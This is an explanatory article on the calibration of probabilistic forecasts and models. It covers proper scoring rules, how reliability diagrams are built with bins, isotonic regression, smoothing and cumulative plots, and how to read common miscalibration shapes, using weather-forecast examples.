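# Calibration curves for probabilistic predictions: how they are built, and why models trained by maximum likelihood are often miscalibrated

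## What does it mean for a probability to be calibrated?

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she gives 20%, and so on for every other probability she uses. The same standard applies to a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk and to the probabilities that a statistical model or a neural network produces. A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots observed frequency against stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. Researchers fit many statistical and machine-learning models by maximum likelihood, which penalises wrong probabilities, but the fitted models are often miscalibrated.

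### Checking a forecast of 70%

If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and the day stays dry, she wasn't necessarily wrong, because her forecast left a 30% chance of no rain. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, trace the difficulty to the data, which contain outcomes (rain or no rain) but not the probabilities behind them. Nobody can therefore directly measure how far a forecast was from the true probability.

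We can check many forecasts together. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, read "the probability of rain is p" as a claim that, in the long run, the frequency of rain is close to p on the days when the forecast is p. This resembles the old definition of probability as the frequency in repeated trials, but it is less demanding because the days need not be alike. A day with a July thunderstorm and a day with a November front can be counted together if the forecast for both was 70%. For this reason Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, holds that the test needs no "true" probability of rain for any particular day.

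To write the definition down, let X stand for what the forecaster knows about a case, f(X) for the probability she states, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every p that f uses.

The condition after the bar groups cases by the forecast they received and ignores everything else about them. A forecaster who always stated P(Y = 1 | X = x), the true probability given all she knows, would meet the definition, but so would many forecasters who know less. Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same day, one giving a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%, as Gopalan and Hu note. Suppose one uses only the month and the other only the wind. If it rains on 60% of the days in this month and on 30% of the days with this wind, both forecasts are calibrated, because they are averages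 over different sets of days.

Users can take calibrated probabilities "at face value", as DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) put it in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain means a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so carrying it has the lower expected loss when p is above 10%. The same rule works when p is any calibrated forecast, however crude, but it can fail when the forecast is miscalibrated. If it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 5%, the user leaves the umbrella at home on those days and has an expected loss of 0.18, when carrying it would have reduced that to 0.08. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a general version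 for repeated decisions with bounded stakes. They show that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret, meaning that they could not have done better in hindsight by treating some forecast value as a different number.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being informative. Suppose she states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, every day. She uses only one value of p, and the event happens with exactly that frequency, so she is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who already knows the base rate learns nothing from her forecasts.

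She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Foster and Hart separate calibration from discrimination with a toy climate in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. The last column below gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better.

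| Forecaster | Odd days (rain) | Even days (dry) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| Sorter with wrong numbers | 75% | 25% | No | Perfectly | 0.0625 |
| Perfect forecaster | 100% | 0% | Yes | Perfectly | 0 |

The sorter gives every wet day a higher probability of rain than every dry day, but it rains on all of her 75% days and none of her 25% days. Her probabilities are less extreme than the frequencies, so she is underconfident. She still scores four times better than the base-rate forecaster, and her error is much easier to correct, because anyone with her record can read 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Relabelling can't help the base-rate forecaster, who gives wet and dry days the same probability.

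Calibration also doesn't prove expertise, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing any meteorology. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by using some randomness and adjusting forecasts to the past record. Foster and Hart conclude that we should judge experts by the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish between cases, but should still want forecasts to be calibrated for the sake of the people who use them.

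### Models that output probabilities

A probabilistic model is a function with adjustable parameters that takes in data about a case and returns a probability. Many models first compute an unrestricted number z, anywhere from minus to plus infinity, and then squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The number z is the logit, or log-odds, of p: z = ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, 0.85 to 70%, 2.2 to 90% and 4.6 to 99%, and probabilities below one half have negative logits. In logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In a neural network, z is the output of the last layer. Doubling every logit turns 70% into 84% and 30% into 16% but keeps the cases in the same order, so a model can discriminate well and still be miscalibrated.

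Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that give the observed outcomes the highest probability. Suppose it rained on 7 days out of 10 and the model uses a single probability of rain, q, for every day. If we treat the days as independent, the probability of this record is q⁷(1 − q)³, which is largest at q = 0.7. So maximum likelihood produces the base-rate forecaster when the model has no information to distinguish one day from another.

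In practice people work with logarithms, since these turn a product over cases into a sum. The log loss of a forecast q is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, or in one line

−y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q).

Minimising the total log loss (machine-learning texts usually call it cross-entropy) is the same thing as maximising the likelihood.

### Why the true probability is the best one to state

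Log loss has a property that matters for everything that follows. Suppose an event has probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster states q. Her expected log loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Differentiating with respect to q gives

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive, so the slope is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it. The expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at q = p. ∎

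When the true probability p is 0.7, predicting 70% gives an expected log loss of 0.611. Predicting 90% gives 0.765, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50%. The extra expected loss from predicting q instead of p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats maximum likelihood as one of a family of methods that each fit a model by optimising a strictly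 proper score.

Some sensible-looking penalties do not make the honest forecast the only best choice. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for forecasting 100%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, class the share of wrong yes-or-no calls as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. Forecasts of 51% and 99% for the same event get the same score, so selecting models by accuracy does not test whether the probabilities themselves are right.

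Log loss and the Brier score differ most when predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If an event happens after a model gave it a 1% probability, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the model gave it 0.1%, the Brier penalty is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the log loss rises to 6.9 and has no upper limit as the probability approaches 0.

The proof covers one event with a known probability and a forecaster who can state any number. A model is fitted to a finite sample and uses the same parameters for every case, so its probabilities cannot be chosen freely for each case. The proof alone therefore does not show that they will be calibrated.

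### More than two outcomes

With three or more possible outcomes, called classes, a forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to one, and "calibrated" can mean several things. The most common definition looks only at the model's top class, the one it gives the highest probability. That probability is called the model's confidence. Among the cases where the confidence is 80%, the top class should be correct 80% of the time. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that this reduces the problem to a binary one, with Y = 1 when the top class is correct, so the earlier definition applies unchanged.

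Checking calibration only for the favoured answer can miss errors in the other probabilities. Imagine a model that gives 60% to dry weather, 30% to rain and 10% to snow every day, in a place where the frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%. Its favoured answer is perfectly calibrated, but a road crew using it to decide about salting would badly underestimate the chance of snow. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) raises the same concern about safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome may have severe consequences. Calibration of every class rules out this error because it requires the definition to hold separately for dry weather, rain and snow.

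A model can be calibrated for every class and still be miscalibrated for the class it rates most likely. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives an example with three classes. Checking class 1 at 40% uses every case in which class 1 gets 40%, including those where another class gets 60%, whereas checking the most likely class at 40% uses only the cases where 40% is the highest probability. Errors that cancel out in the first set of cases may not cancel out in the second.

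Checking only the favoured answer can also hide errors that cancel out. A model may be right on 90% of the days when it gives 80% to "dry" and on 70% of the days when it gives 80% to "rain". If the two kinds of day are equally common, the model is right 80% of the time overall and looks calibrated. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes avoiding this by grouping cases by the favoured class as well as by its probability. The strictest definition groups cases by the whole list of probabilities and requires the frequency of every class to match its probability. This is rarely practical to test with many classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that telling a perfectly calibrated model from a badly calibrated one under this definition takes a sample that grows exponentially with the number of classes.

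### A short history

Meteorologists were the first to study these questions. Hallenbeck wrote about rain forecasts "in percentages of probability" in 1920, and in 1950 *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, by Brier of the US Weather Bureau, introduced the Brier score. He proposed it because forecasters were gaming the existing scores. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 from forecasting the base rate of 30% each time (his formula adds up both outcomes, so it gives twice the modern value). He also grouped 85 forecasts into five ranges and compared them with what happened. Even when the forecast was 80% or more, it rained no more than half the time, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968, according to Gneiting and Raftery.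 The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, which gave researchers very large records to study. Statisticians took up the theory in the early 1980s. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated, and found this awkward because real forecasters have good reason to doubt that they are. DeGroot and Fienberg showed how to compare calibrated forecasters with one another, and that any proper score splits into a part for calibration and a part for how well the forecasts separate the cases. Machine learning researchers took up calibration later. Zadrozny and Elkan were calibrating classifiers with many classes in 2002, but Dimitriadis and colleagues date the surge of interest to the 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated, although those of a decade earlier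 had not been.

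## How is a calibration curve drawn?

To draw a calibration curve, we need to know how often the event happened among all the cases given the same probability. When a forecaster uses only a few probabilities, we can find this by counting. The table below shows an invented record of 100 forecasts by someone who used five different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
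|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |

Each row becomes one point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis: (0.1, 0.20), (0.3, 0.35), (0.5, 0.50), (0.7, 0.65) and (0.9, 0.80). The line through these points lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Events happened more often than forecast when the stated probability was low and less often when it was high, so the forecaster is overconfident.

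The diagram should also show how many forecasts each point represents. One more event among the ten forecasts of 50% would have raised that point from 0.50 to 0.60, but one more among the thirty forecasts of 10% would have raised that point only from 0.20 to 0.23. The counts also determine how much each gap contributes to a model's overall miscalibration. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrate* that two models can have curves that look identical even though one is much worse calibrated, because more of its forecasts fall where the gap is wide. Many authors therefore put a histogram of the forecasts under the curve, while others vary the size of the dots or the thickness of the line.

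### Sorting forecasts into bins

Statistical models seldom output exactly the same probability twice. If every forecast is different, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, each "frequency" comes from a single case. It can only be 0 or 1, and the plot just displays the outcomes. The usual solution is to group similar forecasts into bins, and *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) sets out the recipe. Choose boundaries between 0 and 1 and assign each forecast to the bin that contains it. Then, for a bin k with n_k forecasts, compute the average forecast and the average outcome,

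p̄_k = (1/n_k) Σ p_i and ȳ_k = (1/n_k) Σ y_i,

where both sums run over the cases in the bin. The bin's point on the diagram is (p̄_k, ȳ_k).

Five bins of width 0.2 reproduce the five points of the table, but the curve depends on the choice of bins. A single bin turns all 100 forecasts into one point at (0.46, 0.47), almost on the diagonal, because the forecasts that were too low cancel those that were too high. Xenopoulos and colleagues warn that the same can happen on a smaller scale inside any bin. Very narrow bins avoid the cancelling but hold so few cases that their frequencies vary widely by chance. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, considers no choice of bins perfect and suggests drawing the diagram several times with different numbers of bins to see what changes. In practice many researchers use ten bins or fewer, and Hallenbeck's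 1920 table of rain forecasts also had ten.

The bins can have equal widths or equal counts. Equal-width bins are easy to read, but the middle ones are nearly empty if a model gives mostly extreme probabilities. Equal-count bins make all the points about equally certain. The choice can change whether a model looks calibrated. In an example from Xenopoulos and colleagues, a model looked well calibrated with equal-count bins but clearly miscalibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins.

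Equal counts also cause trouble when forecasts repeat. To split the running table into five bins of 20, we would have to put 20 of the thirty 10% forecasts into the first bin and the other ten into the second. These forecasts are identical, so the choice of 20 is arbitrary. Depending on how the computer sorted them, the first bin could contain none of the six events or all of them, so its frequency could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

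Some authors plot each frequency above the midpoint of the bin instead of above the average forecast, which can move points on or off the diagonal. Suppose we use two bins, one for forecasts below 0.5 and one for the rest. The lower bin has 50 forecasts and 13 events, a frequency of 0.26. Its midpoint is 0.25, so the forecaster seems almost perfectly calibrated there. But her forecasts in that bin averaged 0.18, so plotting the frequency above the average shows a gap of 0.08. With midpoints, it also matters which bin includes a boundary value, and authors differ on this. If there are ten equal bins, a forecast of exactly 0.1 counts toward the point at 0.15 when each bin includes its lower boundary, and toward the point at 0.05 when each includes its upper one.

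Cases don't have to count equally either. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) discusses the insurer's version of the curve, which compares premiums with claims. The analyst must decide whether to count each policy once or weight it by how long it ran. The two averages differ when a policy's length is related to its risk, for example because drivers often cancel a policy after an accident destroys the car.

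However the predictions are binned, the curve should come from held-out data, meaning cases that were not used to fit the model. A flexible model can memorise its training cases and give nearly 100% to every event among them and nearly 0% to the rest. A curve drawn from those cases would lie close to the diagonal at both ends, but it would not show how the model performs on new ones.

### Nine, ten or eleven bins

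*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) shows how fragile binned curves can be on real forecasts. The paper uses day-ahead probabilities of rain in Niamey, Niger, for the 92 days from July to September 2016. One set of forecasts came from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, after a statistical correction.

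They drew the curve for the corrected forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width and got three very different results. With ten bins, the curve has a sharp upward spike at a forecast of about 0.25, which they attribute to a bin with few forecasts in it. A reader who saw only that diagram might look for a meteorological reason why the forecasts failed at 25%. Someone who prefers one conclusion could also pick the number of bins that supports it.

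With about 90 days in ten bins, some instability is unavoidable. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that it can persist even in large data sets and that equal-count bins do not eliminate it, typically because identical forecasts straddle a bin boundary, as in the example above.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Their alternative replaces the choice of bins with the assumption that events do not become rarer as the forecast rises. They draw the curve that best fits the outcomes among all curves that never fall, a method called isotonic regression. An old procedure, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, computes this curve. It sorts the cases by forecast and goes through their outcomes in that order, starting with the lowest forecast. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two and gives both their joint average. If that average is lower than the value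 before it, the algorithm pools again.

Suppose eight different forecasts, in rising order, had the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Case read | Outcome | Fitted values so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 |

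The seventh case requires two rounds of pooling. Its 0 follows a 1, and averaging the two gives 1/2. That is still lower than the 1 before them, so the second round pools all three cases, and averaging them gives 2/3.

The result is a binned curve, with bins of 1, 3, 3 and 1 cases, and each fitted value is the frequency of the event in its bin. Nobody had to choose the bins, so two people with the same data will draw the same curve. The forecasts affect the fitted values only through their order, but their sizes determine where the fitted values go on the horizontal axis.

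Dimitriadis and colleagues call the resulting diagram CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. They plot the fitted value against each original forecast and join the points with straight lines, so each bin appears as a horizontal line. At Niamey, the raw ensemble forecast is the share of 52 members that predict rain. All forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52 fall in one bin, where it rained 48% of the time. These data therefore provide no evidence that rain is more likely after a forecast of 80% than after one of 40%.

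The algorithm leaves the running table unchanged, because the five frequencies already rise from row to row. If only three of the ten 50% forecasts had come true, the frequency in that row would have been 0.30, below the 0.35 in the row before. The algorithm would then have pooled the two rows and given both a frequency of (7 + 3) / (20 + 10), or one third.

Although the method is free to choose its bins, the outcomes limit how many it can use. A bin with one case can only have frequency 0 or 1, a frequency of 1/2 needs at least two cases, and 1/3 or 2/3 needs at least three, so each additional frequency requires more data. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) use this in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* to prove that n yes-or-no outcomes can produce at most about 0.88 n^(2/3) different frequencies. Their formula gives a maximum of 4 for eight cases (which the example reaches),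 20 for a hundred, and about 410 for ten thousand.

The bins at the two ends can still be tiny. In the example, the lowest forecast has a fitted frequency of 0 and the highest has a fitted frequency of 1, each based on one case. The algorithm always fits 0 to the lowest forecast if a non-event followed it, and 1 to the highest if an event followed it, so the ends of a CORP curve are unreliable when they are based on few cases.

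### What the method guarantees

The fitted values on a CORP curve never decrease as the forecast rises. Of all the numbers that could replace the forecasts under this condition, the fitted values have the lowest average penalty on those same cases under every proper scoring rule, however small the data set. They therefore minimise both the Brier score and the log loss, so the CORP curve is also a maximum-likelihood fit.

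The other guarantee is that the CORP curve converges to the true curve as the number of cases, n, grows, provided that the forecasts and outcomes are drawn from one fixed distribution and the true curve never falls. If the forecasts take only a few distinct values, the typical error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many cases. If the forecasts are continuous, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many.

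A fixed number of bins has no such guarantee for continuous forecasts, because a bin of width 0.1 still averages over everything inside it even with a million cases. The number of bins has to grow with the data. With m equal-count bins, each frequency rests on n/m cases and has a variance proportional to m/n. Each bin covers about 1/m of the range, which produces a squared bias proportional to 1/m². The total error,

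m/n + 1/m²,

is smallest when m grows like n^(1/3). If we ignore constants that depend on the data, this means 10 bins for a thousand cases and 100 for a million. Binning then matches CORP's rate for continuous forecasts. In simulations with 128 to 8,192 cases, Dimitriadis and colleagues nevertheless found smaller errors for CORP than for every binning rule they tried, including that one. Their simulated forecasters were perfectly calibrated, however, so the true curve was the diagonal, which suits a method that assumes a rising curve. Where the true curve was almost flat, a very small number of bins did slightly better.

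According to *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026), the performance of isotonic regression relies heavily on the true curve never falling. Suppose events follow 70% of a model's 60% forecasts but only 50% of its 80% forecasts, and it makes both equally often. The algorithm treats the drop as noise and gives both groups a frequency of 60%. The 60% forecasts then appear perfectly calibrated on the diagram, although they were 10 points too low. Pooling is sensible with a handful of cases, because the drop probably is noise, but with thousands it would hide an important fact about the model that a plain binned curve would have shown.

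The large-sample theory also assumes that the cases are independent. Daily weather does not fit this assumption well because wet days come in spells, and Dimitriadis and colleagues leave dependent data to future work. The error bands they draw around the curve, explained in the section on chance, rely on the same assumption.

Using the fitted curve to calculate how miscalibrated a model is requires another precaution, because the algorithm also fits noise in the outcomes. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) therefore fits the curve on one part of the test data and measures the gaps on another, or rotates the parts so that every case is used for both fitting and measurement.

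### Smoothed curves

Bins have hard edges. A forecast of 0.199 counts fully towards one bin and a forecast of 0.201 not at all. Kernel smoothing removes the edges by computing a separate weighted average at every point t on the horizontal axis,

μ̂(t) = Σ K(t, p_i) y_i / Σ K(t, p_i),

where the weight K is largest for forecasts equal to t and declines with distance. The usual weight is a bell curve, exp(−(t − p_i)² / 2σ²). Its width σ, the bandwidth, now does the job that the bin width did before. Near 0 and 1 part of the bell would stick out beyond the possible probabilities, so Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, fold that part back into the range.

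In the running table, 80% of the forecasts at 0.9 came true. With a bandwidth of σ = 0.05, the smoothed curve is also at 0.80 there. With σ = 0.1 it is at 0.78, because the forecasts at 0.7, which came true less often, begin to count, and with σ = 0.2 it is at 0.74. At the lower end, smoothing raises the curve instead. Heavy smoothing thus flattens a rising curve and makes a forecaster look more overconfident than she was. Published bandwidths differ a good deal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes a smoothed measure with a bandwidth of 0.01, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a fixed 0.05 for its curves of language models, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses 0.1, where the smoothed curve mostly agreed with the binned one.

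Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the bandwidth automatically. They smooth the differences between outcomes and forecasts at a given bandwidth, then average the absolute values of the smoothed differences. This average falls or stays level as the bandwidth grows, because errors in opposite directions start to cancel. Exactly one bandwidth therefore equals the average it produces, and they use that bandwidth. It is wider for a badly calibrated model than for a well calibrated one. For the running table it is about 0.07, and the resulting curve passes within half a percentage point of all five points.

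They prove that the number is at least half the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated, and at most twice the square root of that change. The section on measuring miscalibration returns to this. The theorem does not guarantee that the curve is the most accurate possible estimate of the frequencies, and they say that the bandwidth has to balance the two aims.

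Unlike isotonic regression, smoothing can show a curve that falls. One of Błasiok and Nakkiran's demonstrations uses 1,000 artificial forecasts whose true curve goes up and down. But the smoothing formula also produces values where nobody made a forecast. If a forecaster says 50% every day and the event happens half the time, she gets a horizontal line at 0.5 across the whole diagram. Only the point at 50% reflects her forecasts, and there she is perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran therefore make the line thicker where there are more forecasts.

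They also recommend ordinary counting for forecasters who use only a few round numbers. For example, the official rain forecasts at Tampere in Finland for 346 days in 2003 were all multiples of 10%. The forecasts in the running table are similarly limited to a few round values. Another weakness of the smoothed curve is that it can make models hard to compare. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found it hard to choose between two correction methods from such plots, because they do not show how sharp the corrected forecasts are. A method can bring the curve closer to the diagonal by making every forecast vaguer.

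### Adding up the differences

Tygert avoids both bins and bandwidths by giving up on estimating frequencies. He sorts the cases by forecast and keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast,

C_k = (1/n) Σ (y_j − p_j), summed over the k lowest forecasts,

which he plots against k/n, the share of cases counted so far. If the forecasts are calibrated, the differences cancel on average and the line stays near zero. Over any stretch of cases, the slope of the line equals the observed frequency minus the average forecast. For the running table the totals are as follows.

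| Cases counted | Share of cases | Running total C | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts of 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | +0.10 |
| … and of 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.04 | +0.05 |
| … and of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0 |
| … and of 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| … and of 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

Each slope equals the gap between a point on the calibration curve and the diagonal. Overconfidence appears as a hill, because the line climbs where the forecasts are too low and descends where they are too high. An underconfident forecaster would produce a valley. The final height, 0.01, is the base rate of 47% minus the average forecast of 46%.

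No setting can change this plot, apart from the random order of equal forecasts. The horizontal axis gives every case the same space, so the plot also shows how many forecasts each slope is based on. But it is harder to read than an ordinary curve, where we can look up how often the event happened after a forecast of 70%. Here we have to judge the slope at 70% and add it to the forecast. The height of the line at any one place has little direct meaning, because it includes the errors from all the lower forecasts.

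Random noise can also mislead the eye, because a running total of pure chance errors is a random walk, which often seems to drift. Tygert advises trusting only long, steep stretches, and draws a small triangle at the origin whose height indicates the typical size of chance movements. For the running table that height is 0.039, about the same as the hill's, so 100 forecasts are too few to tell this much overconfidence from bad luck.

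He tested the plots on simulated forecasts with known errors. With 1,000 or 10,000 evenly spaced forecasts, binned curves and cumulative plots both worked. With 100 forecasts, the binned curves became hard to interpret. The cumulative plot still showed roughly the right error below 0.2 and above 0.8, and showed that there were too few data in between. He called the advantage mild and thought the choice might be a matter of personal preference.

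In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (2022), Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral, Tygert and colleagues proposed making the cumulative approach the standard. They applied an image classifier to 1,281,167 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The cumulative plot made it easy to see that the classifier was well calibrated on the third of the images where its confidence was at least 0.97. The binned curves did not, even with 128 or 1,024 bins, because they squeezed those images into a narrow strip at the right-hand edge. These were ImageNet's training images, so the result illustrates what the plot can reveal but not how well the classifier would do on new photographs.

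### Curves for many classes

When there are more than two possible outcomes, we have to choose which probabilities and events to plot. Suppose a forecast gives 60% dry, 30% rain and 10% snow, and it rains. A curve for the favoured answer gets one pair from this case, a confidence of 0.6 and an outcome of 0, because "dry" was wrong. Class-by-class curves get three pairs, one for each diagram: 0.6 and 0 for dry, 0.3 and 1 for rain, and 0.1 and 0 for snow. Every method in this section then works as before.

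Machine-learning papers mostly show the curve of the favoured answer, because it needs only one diagram, however many classes there are. Błasiok and Nakkiran draw it for a network that sorts 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The lowest possible confidence in the favoured answer is one divided by the number of classes, so their curve can cover almost the whole horizontal axis, whereas a curve for three classes can't start below one third. Class-by-class curves for the same network would need 1,000 diagrams. In most of them, nearly all the forecasts would lie in the bottom left corner, because each class is right for only about one photograph in a thousand.

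To check a class separately, one has to group the cases by what the model predicted, which is known in advance, not by their true class. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues group by true class when they draw favoured-answer curves for photographs of night snakes, wild boars and sunglasses, among others. Even a calibrated model can be far from the diagonal in such diagrams. For example, a base-rate forecaster who says "dry, 70%" every day, where 70% of days are dry, is calibrated but is right on all of the dry days and none of the wet ones.

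Full calibration compares the whole list of probabilities with the frequencies of all the classes, so it cannot be drawn as a curve. Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, and *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) divides that triangle into bins for three classes of images. Binning becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. If we round every probability to a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible lists for three classes and 92,378 for ten, so with ten classes almost every bin would be empty.

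## What do good and poor curves show, and what can they hide?

Calibration curves tend to depart from the diagonal in a few recognisable ways. The table gives an example of each, showing how often the event happened at each stated probability. The overconfident column repeats the results of the 100 forecasts from the last section.

| Stated probability | Overconfident | Underconfident | Too low throughout | No discrimination |
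|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

### The shapes and their usual causes

An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal. In the table, the stated probabilities rise by 0.8 from the first row to the last, but the frequencies rise by only 0.6. The usual cause is treating evidence as stronger than it is. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely at first, and a radar image raises the probability of rain to 70%, which is a logit of about 0.85. If two colleagues describe the same image and the forecaster counts their reports as separate evidence, she adds that logit twice and arrives at 84%, but it will still rain on only 70% of such days. Models make a similar mistake when they fit accidental patterns in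 their training data.

An underconfident forecaster's curve is steeper than the diagonal. The underconfident forecaster in the table always states half the correct logit. People are underconfident when they hedge towards 50%, and averaging forecasts can have the same effect. If two forecasters have independent evidence and each forecasts 70%, their evidence together supports 84%, but their average forecast is still 70%.

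A curve that lies wholly above or below the diagonal usually means that the model has the wrong base rate. Suppose a diagnostic model is fitted at a clinic where 10% of patients have a disease and used at another where 30% have it. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds of illness for a patient with given symptoms are about 3.9 times higher at the second clinic, because (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9) ≈ 3.9. Every logit is therefore too low by the natural log of that ratio, about 1.35, which produces the fourth column. The curve bows above the diagonal and meets it only at the corners. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate a similar case in which the frequency is the square root of the forecast, so the event occurs after half of the 25% forecasts. If the disease were rarer at the second clinic, the curve would lie below the diagonal.

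One point is not enough to identify a calibration curve's shape. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Both points are far below the diagonal, but either could belong to a curve that is too flat or to one that is too low everywhere. We would need outcomes for the pundits' low forecasts to tell which.

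A nearly horizontal curve means that the event happens about equally often whatever probability the forecaster gives, perhaps because she relies on something unrelated to it. If she used each of the five probabilities as often as the forecaster in the running table does, her expected Brier score would be 0.34. A forecaster who always gave the base rate of 47% would have an expected score of 0.25 and a diagram with just one point, on the diagonal.

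### What "below the diagonal" means

A point below the diagonal means that the stated probability was too high. Whether the forecaster is overconfident depends on what the horizontal axis measures. If it measures the probability of rain, a forecaster who says 70% and gets rain 60% of the time is overconfident. One who says 30% and gets rain 15% of the time is underconfident, even though her point is also below the diagonal, because she should have been surer that it would stay dry. If the axis measures confidence in the favoured answer, every point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence.

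To redraw the running table this way, we count a 10% forecast of rain as 90% confidence in dry weather. Of the 50 forecasts with 90% confidence, 24 + 16 = 40 were right, or 80%. Of the 40 with 70% confidence, 13 + 13 = 26 were right, or 65%. The rain curve crossed the diagonal, but the confidence curve is below it at both 70% and 90%. At 50% there is no favoured answer, so we have to pick one arbitrarily. If it had rained on only three of the ten days with that forecast, the point would be at 0.3 if we picked rain and 0.7 if we picked dry weather.

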